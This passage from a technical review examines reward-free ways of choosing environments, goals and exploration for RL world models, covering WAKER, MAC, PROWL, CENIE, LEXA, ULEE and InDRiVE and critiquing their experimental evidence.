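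### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. *No Regrets* (2024) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), both on reward-based environment design, cite WAKER.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests MIST-WM, the closest descendant of WAKER, on simulated locomotion and robot manipulation. MIST-WM keeps an error score for each combination of environment and task and always collects more data for the one with the highest score, whereas WAKER samples at random, favouring high scores. MIST-WM's score is the sum of reward prediction error and ensemble disagreement, so its curriculum, unlike WAKER's, is not reward-free.

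When Feng and colleagues replaced the curriculum with a random order, performance fell, and it fell more on new combinations of skills and objects than on single tasks. This agrees with WAKER's results but supports them only indirectly, because the experiment does not separate the effect of disagreement from that of the reward term, and the baselines include Plan2Explore but not WAKER.

Li and Leonetti (2026) test error-driven environments more directly in *Adversarial Curriculum Generation for World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, which does not cite WAKER. They use MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with walls, doors, keys and lava. A second network, the editor, changes up to half the editable cells of an 8 by 8 map and earns a reward when the world model predicts badly on the edited map. An agent acting at random then collects data on that map. The main baseline makes random edits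 under the same limit.

Training on the edited maps led to accurate predictions on 15 unseen, more complicated maps with far less data than training on random edits, though random edits eventually reached a comparable error. Training directly on the 15 target maps was the least efficient of the three, because an agent acting at random rarely reaches the doors and keys in a complicated map.

The improvement may not come entirely from rewarding prediction error, because the editor also earns rewards for solvable maps, long routes to the goal and novelty. Removing the novelty reward clearly made the world model worse, but Li and Leonetti did not try removing the error reward. They also measured only prediction error and trained no task policies, so their experiment cannot show whether the better models would have made an agent more robust.

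The two studies also differ on how WAKER's lead over domain randomisation changes as data accumulate. Rigter and colleagues' learning curves show that the lead tends to grow, and they suggest that the method might be especially effective at larger scale. Li and Leonetti found that the lead shrank, and they point out that random maps can eventually cover most of what can be learned in such a simple world. Both patterns could be stages of the same process, in which a curriculum gains a lead while hard cases are scarce in the data and loses it once random sampling has supplied enough of them. Rigter and colleagues' runs stopped after six days, when the lead was still growing on many tasks, so nobody knows whether domain randomisation would have caught up.

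## Other reward-free ways to choose environments and goals

Without a task reward, an agent can measure several things besides ensemble disagreement, including its world model's prediction error, the uncertainty of those predictions, the novelty of its experience, and how often it reaches goals it has set for itself. Researchers have tried all of these signals, but none of the main studies repeats WAKER's full test, which uses the signal to choose environments, trains a world model on them, and tests policies trained inside that model in hard environments. Some methods choose environments but have only been tested on prediction. Others train policies without a world model, or choose what the agent does in environments that are picked by hand or at random.

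### Prediction error on edited maps

Li and Leonetti call their grid-world method Model-driven Adversarial Curriculum (MAC). It scores maps by prediction error, which requires only one world model, whereas disagreement requires several networks. But the agent has to act on a map before MAC can measure the error there, while WAKER can update its estimates from imagined steps.

Each round of training starts with six small maps that contain only floor and walls. The editor network reads each map along with a summary of where on the grid the world model predicted badly in the previous round. It then makes all its changes at once, adding objects such as doors, keys and lava. An agent acts at random on the edited map, and the editor earns

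reward = λ₁ × prediction error + λ₂ × validity + λ₃ × diversity

The λs are fixed weights. Prediction error is the model's mean squared error over the agent's steps, and diversity measures how far the new map is from the most similar earlier ones. The validity term depends on whether a search algorithm finds a route to the goal cell. If it does, the editor gets a bonus that grows with the length of the shortest route. Otherwise, the editor gets a penalty and MAC discards the data.

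The validity term uses a little task information, because it depends on where the goal is. Li and Leonetti justify the term by arguing that an unsolvable map may confine the agent to a small area, where it misses important transitions. Checking that the agent can reach most of the map would serve the same purpose without using the goal's location.

Because the editor keeps changing the maps, the world model could forget what it learned from earlier ones. MAC has two protections against this. It mixes stored transitions from earlier rounds into the training data, and it adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in those rounds, a technique called elastic weight consolidation:

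loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × the sum over i of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Here wᵢ is a weight of the network, and Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier predictions depend on it. WAKER has no such penalty and relies on its data buffer.

The world model in these experiments is much narrower than Dreamer. Its input is a small window around the agent, and it predicts only what will change there. This is enough because no action in these worlds depends on anything outside the window. A model that has learned how a door opens can therefore apply this anywhere on any map. Most of what happens in the window on the 15 held-out test maps can also happen on a small training map, even though the test layouts are new and more complicated, with goals behind several closed doors, for example.

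Li and Leonetti averaged their results over five runs and gave errors on changing cells 100 times the weight of errors on static background. To explain why MAC needed less data than random editing, they compared the model's error on newly edited maps with its error on the test maps. For roughly the first 20,000 transitions, MAC's maps were harder for the model than the test maps, and later they were about as hard. Randomly edited maps became easier than the test maps after about 15,000 transitions, so from then on the model learned little from much of the new data.

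Without the diversity reward, the editor kept producing similar maps. Removing the summary of past errors did much less harm, as the editor still matched the full version for about 15 rounds and did only slightly worse afterwards.

Li and Leonetti's experiments cannot show that MAC separates learnable structure from uninformative noise, as they conclude, because the worlds are deterministic and fully observed and so contain no noise. The experiments also leave out locked doors, because the model has no memory of whether the agent is carrying a key. With locked doors, the model would keep making some errors however much data it had, and the editor could earn a steady reward by adding such doors to every map. Only the diversity term would discourage this.

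### Prediction error as a guide to behaviour

Prediction error can also guide what an agent does within a single environment. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) applies this to a 1.3-billion-parameter world model of Minecraft. A policy plays the game and receives a higher reward when the model's predicted video differs from the real video. The model then trains on those recordings. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy trained on human play. When this penalty was too weak, the policy learned to swing the camera around, which produced large errors but little useful data.

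With a stronger penalty, PROWL improved predictions in three kinds of task that the model had not trained on. The baseline received the same amount of extra training on data from the unmodified reference policy. Compared with the baseline, PROWL's error was 2.5% lower in the model's latent space and 3.9% lower in predicted motion. The baseline's extra training alone cut the motion error by 9%, so most of the total improvement in motion did not come from searching for errors.

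On the hardest tenth of the clips, PROWL's advantage over the baseline grew to 6.9% for motion but shrank to 1.6% for latent error. Güzel and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used different configurations for different tests, so these small differences are weak evidence. The benefit of targeting errors was modest in Minecraft, which is much closer than a small grid to the environments where a curriculum would be most useful.

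### Model uncertainty across many games

In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), Savov, Kazemi and colleagues use the world model's uncertainty to collect data for a generative model of video games. Their model, an open reimplementation of Genie, generates the next frames from past frames and the player's actions. It is meant to simulate games with good image quality, and they do not train task policies inside it.

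The model divides each frame into patches and describes each patch with one of 1,024 codes. When it predicts a patch, it assigns a probability to every code. The entropy of those probabilities measures its uncertainty and reaches a maximum of 10 bits when all the codes are equally likely. An exploring agent's reward is the average entropy over the most uncertain quarter of the patches. The rest are mostly static background, which the model predicts easily, so including them would dilute the signal.

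Savov and colleagues assembled 974 retro games and labelled them by type of movement, camera view and direction of control. They selected the 483 platform games, trained the model on random play in 200 of them, and then continued with random play in 50 games whose controls they had matched. For each of three games, they then trained a separate exploring agent and fine-tuned the model on that agent's recordings. They fine-tuned the comparison model in the same way on random play.

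The table shows the results when the model generates frames one after another. Image accuracy is in decibels, and a gain of 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth. Control is how many decibels the prediction loses when the model receives a random action instead of the true one, so a higher number means the model responds more to the player.

| Game | Accuracy, random data | Accuracy, exploration data | Control, random data | Control, exploration data |
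|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.8 | 33.6 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros | 34.9 | 37.8 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 22.2 | 29.5 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

These gains are large, and in Smurfs the improvement corresponds to cutting the squared error to less than a fifth. The test is sensible because its recordings come from agents trained on each game's own reward, so it measures accuracy in the places a competent player reaches. The model being tested is trained without rewards.

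Unlike ensemble disagreement, entropy does not distinguish a lack of data from randomness, so an agent that maximises it could spend all its time watching something random. In these three games, the agents instead learned to move forward and get past obstacles, because moving forward brings new scenery into view. Moving forward is also the task in a platform game, so maximising entropy happened to produce useful behaviour. A puzzle game would be a harder test, because progress may hardly change the picture.

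Savov and colleagues compared their agent with two curiosity-driven agents that used other signals. The model made its worst predictions on recordings from their own agent, which shows that this agent found harder material. They did not fine-tune models on the other two agents' recordings, so the comparison does not show that the model also learns more from harder material.

The exploring agent chooses its actions within games that people selected. A natural next step would be to average the entropy over each of the 50 games and collect more data from those with high averages, as WAKER does with terrains. The scores would first need adjusting, because a game with a busy background may have high entropy even when the model has learned it well. WAKER had the same problem with disagreement when one model covered both walking and pushing blocks.

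### Coverage of the least explored environments

Another option is to ignore the model's predictions and measure how widely the agent explores. Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli (2021), in *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments*, train a single exploration policy for a whole class of environments and concentrate on those it explores least. Their measure is the entropy of the agent's visits:

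H = −(the sum over s of d(s) × ln d(s))

where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms has an entropy of 1.39. If it spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.17.

A policy that maximises average entropy can still explore poorly in a rare or difficult environment. Mutti and colleagues instead maximise the CVaR of the entropy, which is its average over the fraction α of episodes with the lowest entropy. Their algorithm, αMEPOL, runs a batch of episodes, estimates the entropy of each, and updates the policy using only the lowest-entropy episodes. With 100 episodes and α = 0.2, it uses 20.

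The first test of αMEPOL used a four-room grid with a slope that pushes the agent in one direction. In 80% of episodes, the slope faces south and exploring is easy. In the other 20%, it faces north and keeps the agent out of the two bottom rooms. αMEPOL had about the same average coverage as a version that maximises average entropy. But that version explored well on the south slope and poorly on the north slope, while αMEPOL explored about equally well on both.

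The difference also affected later tasks. After reward-free pre-training, Mutti and colleagues used each exploration policy as a starting point for learning to reach 50 random goals, with a reward only near the goal. On the north slope, starting from the average-based policy was not significantly better than starting from scratch, whereas starting from αMEPOL's policy worked well on both slopes. αMEPOL also did better in the hardest case in a class of ten grids, in a small image-based maze, and for a simulated four-legged robot on stairs.

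Two of the grid experiments compared αMEPOL with MAML, which had full access to the task rewards while it learned a starting policy designed for fast adaptation. Learning from αMEPOL's reward-free policy still worked better in every configuration. Mutti and colleagues suggest that MAML has difficulty learning one starting policy for such varied tasks, so the result may reflect a weakness of MAML more than a strength of training without rewards.

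αMEPOL does not choose environments. A fixed distribution draws them, and the algorithm then decides which episodes count. This wastes data, because most episodes have no effect on the update. Drawing the difficult environment more often, as WAKER would, could avoid some of this waste. Mutti and colleagues also set α equal to the probability of the hardest environment, which a user may not know, though they regard α as a choice about how much risk to accept.

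Low entropy may also be due to the environment rather than poor exploration by the agent. A narrow corridor has few places to visit, so even a perfect explorer has low entropy there. αMEPOL would keep concentrating on the corridor even after the agent had fully explored it. Correcting for this, as regret does for rewards, would require knowing the best possible coverage of each environment.

### Novelty of the agent's experience

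Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, use novelty to choose the environments themselves. Their method, CENIE, keeps a buffer of the states and actions from the agent's recent training and fits a mixture of bell curves to it. The mixture gives a probability density p for any state and action x, and the novelty of an environment is

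novelty = −(the average of ln p(x) over the agent's steps there)

A density of 0.01 at every step gives a novelty of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. The score measures how unfamiliar the experience is, not how unfamiliar the environment's parameters are. Two terrains with different parameters may require exactly the same movements, and a method that compared only the parameters would wrongly treat the second as new.

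CENIE computes its novelty score without reward, but the complete method needs reward because it combines novelty with estimated regret to decide which environments the agent should revisit, and it trains the agent on an ordinary task reward. Teoh and colleagues also tested versions that rank environments by novelty alone. These versions still depend on reward, because the agent learns from the task reward and its behaviour determines which states and actions enter the buffer.

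The most informative results come from a car-racing simulation in which Teoh and colleagues trained agents on random tracks and tested them on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits. The average scores were 214 for domain randomisation, 392 for a curriculum based on regret, 465 for the same curriculum based on novelty, and 553 for the two combined. Choosing environments by novelty, which does not use the reward, therefore worked better than choosing them by estimated regret, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

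Novelty did not always beat regret. In maze navigation, it did better on six of eight test mazes when a random generator supplied new mazes, but slightly worse when the generator made small changes to earlier ones. With a two-legged walker on obstacle courses, novelty matched regret with the random generator and did worse when the generator made small changes to earlier courses. Teoh and colleagues suggest that exploration matters more in the mazes because the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal.

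Wider coverage did not guarantee better performance either. On the obstacle courses, adding novelty to the regret-based curriculum raised the share of states and actions covered from 43% to 55% with the random generator and to 48% with gradual changes. The agents trained with gradual changes still did better on the tests. Teoh and colleagues think this is because those courses start easy and gradually become harder, which lets the agent make better use of what it covers.

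For a world model, novelty is only an indirect sign of what remains to be learned. The model may predict a new terrain well if it resembles familiar ones, or a familiar terrain badly if its dynamics are complicated. CENIE's formula also gives higher scores to environments with more varied experience, even if they are familiar. Suppose the agent's steps spread evenly over 10 cells in one environment and over 1,000 different cells in another, and the buffer holds equal amounts of data from both. With an exact density model, their novelty scores would be 3.0 and 7.6, although neither contains anything new.

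αMEPOL leans the other way, because it concentrates on environments where the agent's visits have low entropy. It would select the 10-cell environment and CENIE the 1,000-cell one. Both methods aim for broad exploration, so a reward-free score can sound reasonable and still send the agent to the wrong place. WAKER's disagreement has the advantage that it should become small in both environments once the model has learned them.

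### Goals that the agent sets for itself

An agent can also create variety by changing its goals while the environment stays the same. An exploration policy may visit a state once by luck without learning to return to it. Setting that state as a goal makes the agent practise reaching it.

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin et al., 2021) introduced LEXA, which trains two policies inside one world model. The explorer seeks ensemble disagreement, as in Plan2Explore. The achiever learns in imagination to reach the state shown in a goal image. These images are drawn at random from the agent's stored experience, so the achiever practices reaching states the explorer found. The two policies take turns acting in the real environment, and the achiever's data helps correct model errors along the paths to its goals. At test time, a person supplies a goal image, and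 the achiever tries to match it without further training.

The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the goal, and Mendonca and colleagues tried two. One compares the latent codes of the current state and the goal image, and the other uses a network to predict how many steps separate them. The table shows the percentage of goals reached in four simulated settings, along with the best result among four earlier methods.

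| Method | Kitchen | Two blocks and bins | Four-legged robot | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, number of steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, latent codes | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| Best earlier method | 0.2 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |

The best measure depends on the task. Comparing codes works well when the goal is a body pose. In the kitchen, it rewards the robot for putting its arm where the goal image shows it, even if the kettle is in the wrong place. Counting steps works better there because moving the kettle takes many more steps than moving the arm. LEXA uses no task reward, but whoever chooses the measure needs some idea of what the tasks will involve.

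Mendonca and colleagues also compared LEXA with Plan2Explore on seven standard control tasks by turning each reward into a goal image. LEXA scored higher on four, with very large differences for standing with the walker (957 against 331) and for a reaching task (937 against 66). On two of the tasks it lost, the gap was only a few points. The comparison slightly favours LEXA, because its scores come from early stopping. It also covers only tasks that a still image can describe, such as standing and balancing. Goal images cannot replace reward functions in general, because a single image cannot distinguish running from a mid-stride pose.

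Drawing goals at random from past experience is equivalent to domain randomisation, and later methods choose goals more carefully. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) replaces LEXA's random goals with ones optimised for exploration. The agent travels to a promising place, then explores from there.

The strongest recent work on self-set goals does not use a world model. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trains a policy that learns from its own attempts over many episodes. The method, called ULEE, selects goals of medium difficulty and defines difficulty after practice:

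difficulty = 1 − success rate over the last K episodes

Suppose the agent fails to reach a goal in its first 20 episodes and then succeeds in seven of the next ten. With K = 10, the difficulty is 0.3. A measure based on first attempts would rate the goal as impossible, and the curriculum might drop it even though the agent can learn it quickly. Some curricula that use environments written by language models also use success rates, but they define success as completing an externally defined task.

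ULEE finds goals with a second policy, which earns a reward for reaching states that would be difficult for the main policy. This policy has visited every candidate goal, so the agent does not waste time on unreachable states. A separate network predicts the difficulty of each candidate from recent results, so ULEE does not have to test them all. ULEE then picks at random among goals with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.

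Pappalardo tested ULEE in grid worlds with four or six rooms, each with its own rules for how objects interact. The agent sees only a small area around itself. Given 20 episodes to explore unfamiliar worlds, it reached more than twice as many goals as an agent that moved at random or one pre-trained with DIAYN, a method that learns a set of distinct skills without rewards. Measuring difficulty after practice instead of immediately helped more as the worlds became harder. The agent still could not solve the hardest tasks, and in two of the three sets of worlds, it earned no reward on 60% of tasks even after practice.

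As with LEXA, the definition of a goal had a large effect. In one version, the agent had to reproduce the number of each kind of object in the grid. In the other, it had to reproduce the exact grid and its own position. On a separate test that required unlocking a door, the object-count version scored 0.75 and the exact-grid version scored 0.02. In a large empty room, where the agent only has to navigate, the object-count version scored lower, at 0.23 compared with 0.53, though these scores varied widely between runs. Defining goals by object counts helps the agent with tasks about objects, so it is a form of task information even though it involves no reward.

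ULEE and LEXA have complementary strengths. ULEE trains across many different worlds and selects its goals carefully, but its policy cannot practise a new task in imagination. LEXA has a world model but draws its goals at random, and in the main experiments it trains a separate agent for each environment. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) comes close to combining these strengths by matching goals to the agent's current ability and training its policy inside a Dreamer-type world model. Its goals come from demonstrations of the task, however, so it is not reward-free in this report's sense. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a two-level agent whose world model would supply the signals for setting goals, but reports no results for it.

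Goals that an agent sets for itself cannot replace a curriculum over environments, for the reason Richens and colleagues give. But the two could be combined, with one rule choosing the environment and another choosing the goal to pursue in it.

The table compares these methods with WAKER.

| Method | Signal | What it chooses | Task information | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAKER | Ensemble disagreement | Environment settings | None during data collection | Policy scores in hard and unfamiliar environments, image error |
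| MAC (Li and Leonetti) | Prediction error, validity and diversity | Changes to maps | Location of the goal | Prediction error on 15 unseen maps |
| PROWL (Güzel and colleagues) | Prediction error | Actions | No reward, but human play as a reference | Video prediction error |
| Exploring agent of Savov and colleagues | Entropy of predictions | Actions | Rewards only to build the tests | Image accuracy, response to controls |
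| αMEPOL (Mutti and colleagues) | Entropy of visits in the worst episodes | Episodes that update the policy | None in pre-training, rewards afterwards | Coverage, task scores after further training |
| CENIE (Teoh and colleagues) | Novelty and regret | Environments to revisit | Reward trains the agent and gives the regret estimate | Policy scores in unseen environments |
| LEXA (Mendonca and colleagues) | Disagreement for exploring, random choice for goals | Actions and goals | Choice of distance measure | Success at 40 goal images, scores on control tasks |
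| ULEE (Pappalardo) | Success rate after practice | Goals | Definition of a goal | Goals reached, task scores after practice and further training |

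## Experiments comparing reward-free with reward-driven world models

The main studies comparing reward-free with reward-driven training vary how the agent explores rather than which environments it trains in. The reward-free agents follow an intrinsic reward, while the reward-driven agents follow a task reward from the start. Neither group has a curriculum like WAKER's. The results are therefore direct evidence about whether to train without a task reward, but only indirect evidence about whether to choose environments without one.

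Reward-free training could improve learning speed, reuse or robustness, which are easy to confuse. A walker that learns to run with half the usual practice shows faster learning, and if the same world model also supports flipping, that shows reuse. Robustness here means that the walker would stay upright on steeper hills, which neither result shows. Most of the evidence concerns learning speed and reuse.

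### Plan2Explore against Dreamer

Sekar and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2020 on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input. Plan2Explore and Dreamer both had 3.5 million steps, but Dreamer received the task reward throughout. Plan2Explore's zero-shot policies averaged 564, about 81% of Dreamer's average of 695. Plan2Explore scored higher only on hopping (433 against 337) and on spinning an object with a finger (655 against 334). Its score was far lower on walking with a four-legged robot (183 against 921).

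Plan2Explore and Dreamer scored closer together in a few-shot test on eight tasks. Plan2Explore averaged 644 after a million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice, while Dreamer averaged 700 with the reward available for all 1.15 million steps. The comparison is fair because it counts Plan2Explore's exploration steps as part of its training.

Sekar and colleagues took the data Dreamer had collected while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forwards and used it to train policies for running backwards and for flipping in both directions. These policies did about as badly as ones based on random exploration, and Plan2Explore beat them on all three tasks. Data collected for one task can thus be nearly useless for another, even when the body and the ground are the same.

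The individual scores are rough because each comes from only three runs, and the averages are more reliable. Plan2Explore scored 911 on walking but 331 on standing. The walking reward never exceeds the standing reward at any step, so the walking policy would have scored at least 911 on standing. Dreamer's scores have the same oddity, with 966 on walking and 656 on standing.

### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards

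Keller and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2026, testing 24 intrinsic rewards in the same kind of agent. Nine rewards are for curiosity, meaning prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four are for visiting rarely seen states, and eleven are for "competency", roughly the ability to produce outcomes that the agent can tell apart.

They also tried three world model designs. Standard DreamerV3 reconstructs each observation. The other two have no decoder. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's features for the next observation, and R2-Dreamer aligns the latent state with those for the current observation.

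The first test covered 25 control tasks, with DreamerV3 as the world model and readings from the robot's own body sensors instead of images. After a million steps of exploration, many of the intrinsic rewards led to zero-shot policies that matched an agent trained on the task. This is much better than Plan2Explore's 81%, though the two figures are not directly comparable. Keller and colleagues summarise the 25 tasks by an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results. An agent could fail completely on six tasks without lowering this score, so the match holds for the middle of the range and shows little about performance on the hardest tasks.

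The second test used Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and crafts tools. Many achievements depend on earlier ones; for example, the agent cannot make a stone pickaxe until it has found the materials and learned to combine them. After five million steps of exploration, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained score. Several methods that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks gave no benefit here.

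Keller and colleagues attribute the drop on Craftax to its chains of achievements, which require long memory and planning. Coverage probably matters too, because an explorer that never makes the first tool collects no data about anything the tool makes possible. Craftax's image inputs alone do not explain the drop, because reward-free models also did well on the walker when they learned from images.

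Even 51% is somewhat optimistic, because it is the best result among 24 intrinsic rewards and three model designs. Someone training without a task reward has no score for choosing the best combination in advance. The best combination also varied by environment, so a user could not simply reuse one from an earlier project. Curiosity was the safest family of intrinsic rewards overall.

Disagreement's performance among the 24 matters for WAKER. Keller and colleagues averaged the gain from pretraining over nine few-shot settings and expressed it as a share of the task-trained score. Disagreement gained 19.8%, plain prediction error 17.7%, and random network distillation (RND) 20.1%. RND trains one network to copy the output of a fixed random network and rewards the agent where the copy is poor, which happens mostly on unfamiliar input. Never Give Up, which multiplies RND by a measure of novelty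 within the current episode, gained 23.8%. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable choice, but not a clearly better one.

### One model for several tasks

Keller and colleagues also ran a better-controlled version of the cheetah experiment. All agents collected a million steps in the walker's standing environment, one using the standing reward and the others using intrinsic rewards. Each world model was then used to produce zero-shot policies for standing, walking and running. Because the body, ground and number of steps were the same for all agents, differences in the results come from how the agents behaved while collecting data.

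The best reward-free models supported all three tasks (standing, walking and running) about as well as an agent trained on each task separately, both from body sensors and from images. Curiosity gave the largest gains over the agent that had trained on standing. This is good evidence for reuse, but only within narrow limits, because the tasks build on one another and the walker stayed on flat ground.

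Keller and colleagues found limits to reuse in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm explored for a million steps before they tested it on six tasks. RND succeeded at the microwave task in every test. No intrinsic reward produced a policy that could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner, in 20% of tests.

### Five million steps of preparation

The study's most impressive result comes from few-shot training in Craftax. Keller and colleagues kept the pretrained world model and its stored data, replaced the policy and reward predictor with new ones, and allowed 500,000 steps with the task reward. The best agent, which had explored with Never Give Up, scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and would have needed about 3.11 million, or 6.2 times as many, to reach 15.8.

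This comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps to reach the performance the other agent could have reached after 3.11 million. If Craftax with its usual reward is the only task that matters, reward-driven training takes fewer steps.

Reward-free pretraining could require fewer steps overall if the pretrained model is reused across tasks. Pretraining takes five million steps once, and each task then needs about 2.6 million fewer. For two tasks, the reward-free route needs 6 million steps in total and the reward-driven route 6.2 million, and the difference grows with each further task. This assumes that the second task would benefit as much as the first, which the experiment did not test, because Craftax has one reward. The calculation also counts all steps equally. If exploration can run unattended but a person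 must judge every step with a reward, pretraining may be worthwhile even for one task.

Keller and colleagues acknowledge the missing steps and describe their multipliers as rough estimates. The 6.2 multiplier may also be too high because the two agents were scored differently. The pretrained agent always took its preferred action when tested, while the agent trained from scratch was scored during learning, when it sampled its actions from its policy. Agents often score higher without sampling. The gap between 15.8 and 5.9 does not have this problem, because both scores come from tests in which the agent always took its preferred action.

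These results concern only how fast the agent learns. It is trained and tested in the same game, so they show that exploration gave it a useful start, but not that its policy would still work if the rules changed.

### When more imagination makes adaptation worse

More practice inside a good world model should improve a policy. On the walker, Keller and colleagues gave the task policy 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 training updates in imagination before it began to practise in the real environment. More updates raised both the zero-shot score and the score after real practice.

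In Craftax, increasing the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the zero-shot score but lowered the score after 500,000 real steps. With 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score stopped improving and the score after 500,000 real steps fell much further. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model represents familiar situations well but represents the transitions needed for further progress badly. A policy that trains in the model for a long time becomes very good at handling those familiar situations and commits to that behavior, which makes it slower to learn anything else.

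The policy in the 500,000-update condition had also trained alongside the world model during pretraining, while the policies in the other two conditions started fresh on the finished model. This difference could explain part of the large final drop, but not the smaller drop between 5,000 and 50,000 updates.

How long to train a policy in imagination therefore depends on its use. Long training makes sense if the policy will be used without further learning. If it will keep learning in the real environment, as Rigter and colleagues recommend when WAKER's exploration falls short, a policy with less training in imagination may be a better starting point. The zero-shot score is a poor guide to which policy will adapt best.

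### Driving in an unfamiliar town

In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) come closest to testing robustness. They trained agents in one small town in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them in another. The agent receives a 128 by 128 image in which colours mark the type of object, such as road or vehicle. This removes most differences in appearance between the towns, so mainly the layout changes. The agent picks one of three steering positions and one of three throttle levels ten times a second. It has no brake, so it can slow down only by coasting.

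InDRiVE explores using ensemble disagreement for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving. It then trains with a task reward for 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, while its world model stays frozen. One variant replaces disagreement with RND, and another replaces it with ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next latent features. The reward-driven baseline is a DreamerV3 agent that receives the task reward for all 510,000 steps.

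A test drive succeeds if the car completes its route without colliding, committing a lane violation, driving the wrong way or leaving the road. The table shows the average success rate over four routes, in per cent.

| Method | Lane following, training town | Lane following, new town | Collision avoidance, training town | Collision avoidance, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (InDRiVE) | 97.6 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
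| RND | 95.7 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| ICM | 81.7 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| DreamerV3 with task reward | 100 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 88.4 |

The lane-following results look like a real gain in robustness. DreamerV3 had a perfect score in the training town but lost 11 points in the new one. The disagreement agent scored 2.4 points below DreamerV3 in the training town and 4.7 points above it in the new one. RND held up even better, losing less than a point, so the gain was not specific to disagreement.

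The collision-avoidance results differ because the disagreement agent already led DreamerV3 by 4.3 points in the training town. Its lead grew to 6.4 points in the new town, so only about two points appeared with the change of town, and the rest reflects a policy that was already better. In the new town, RND finished within half a point of DreamerV3 and ICM finished below it, so reward-free training by itself did not make the car safer there.

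A smaller drop does not always mean a higher success rate in the new town. On lane following, ICM lost only 2.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the disagreement agent, but its success rate in the new town was 14 points lower than the disagreement agent's. ICM's figures also call for extra caution because two of its collision-avoidance scores in the new town match two of its lane-following scores to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error.

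Khanzada and Kwon do not report performance over the worst tenth of drives, which is this report's measure of robustness. The closest substitute is performance on the hardest route, a loop with both left and right turns. In the new town, the disagreement agent completed this route in 88.4% of lane-following drives and 85.6% of collision-avoidance drives, compared with 83.4% and 78.0% for DreamerV3. RND had the best lane-following result, at 90%.

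The two tasks are also more similar than their names suggest, because their rewards combine the same terms with different weights and both use the same definition of success. The lane-following task has a higher target speed and puts more weight on staying in lane, while the other has a larger penalty for collisions. An agent that does well at both shows some reuse, but much less than the walker that can run and flip.

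### Equal steps on unequal roads

Khanzada and Kwon matched the total number of real steps, so for a single task their comparison is fairer than the Craftax one. For two tasks, the reward-free method takes 520,000 steps for one exploration run and two short practice runs, about half the 1.02 million steps that two DreamerV3 agents take.

But the agents spent those steps on different sets of roads. During exploration, the car started each episode at a random point in the training town and could drive anywhere, and the traffic density changed every 10,000 steps. The task reward, in contrast, depends on waypoints along a route, and the only routes Khanzada and Kwon describe are the four fixed ones they also used for testing. DreamerV3 therefore seems to have trained only on those four routes, where it reached a perfect score at lane following.

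Overfitting, rather than the reward, could explain the reward-driven agent's 11-point loss. An agent that drives the same four routes for 14 hours can come to depend on their particular bends and junctions. The reward-free agents saw the whole town and then spent only 17 minutes on the routes, with a frozen world model, so they had little opportunity to overfit. The comparison therefore changes both the reward and the range of situations the car meets, and an environment curriculum controls the second.

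Training DreamerV3 on the task reward, with random starting points and randomly generated routes throughout the town, would separate the effect of reward-free training from that of road variety. If DreamerV3 then lost only three or four points in the new town, the variety of roads would explain most of the advantage. If it still lost about eleven, the case for reward-free training would be considerably stronger.

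Using only one pair of towns also limits the result. Five training runs and many test drives reduce the noise within each town, but they cannot show how the agents would do in a third. The new town might contain a junction that DreamerV3 handles badly, or lack one that the disagreement agent would have failed. RND leads disagreement by 1.3 points on lane following, but that order could easily reverse in other towns, especially as Khanzada and Kwon do not report how much the training runs differed.

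### Task information in episode endings

An agent can learn about a task without ever receiving its reward if episodes end when something goes wrong. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes this problem in Atari games. In Breakout, where the player has to keep a ball in play, an agent whose only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive can get a high score. The researchers therefore hid the end-of-episode signal from their curious agents, which then had no reason to avoid dying unless what followed was dull.

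In InDRiVE's reward-free phase, an episode ends if the car hits something, crosses a lane marking, drives the wrong way, leaves the road or stands still for a minute. Apart from standing still, these are the same events that count as failures in the tests. The world model also learns to predict whether an episode will continue, so it gets information about these failures before it receives any task reward.

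The effect on behaviour could be large. If the car earns an intrinsic reward of 1 per step, its discounted future rewards total 100 at the study's discount factor of 0.99, and a crash forfeits all of them. The agent then has nearly the same incentive to avoid crashes as it would with an explicit crash penalty of 100.

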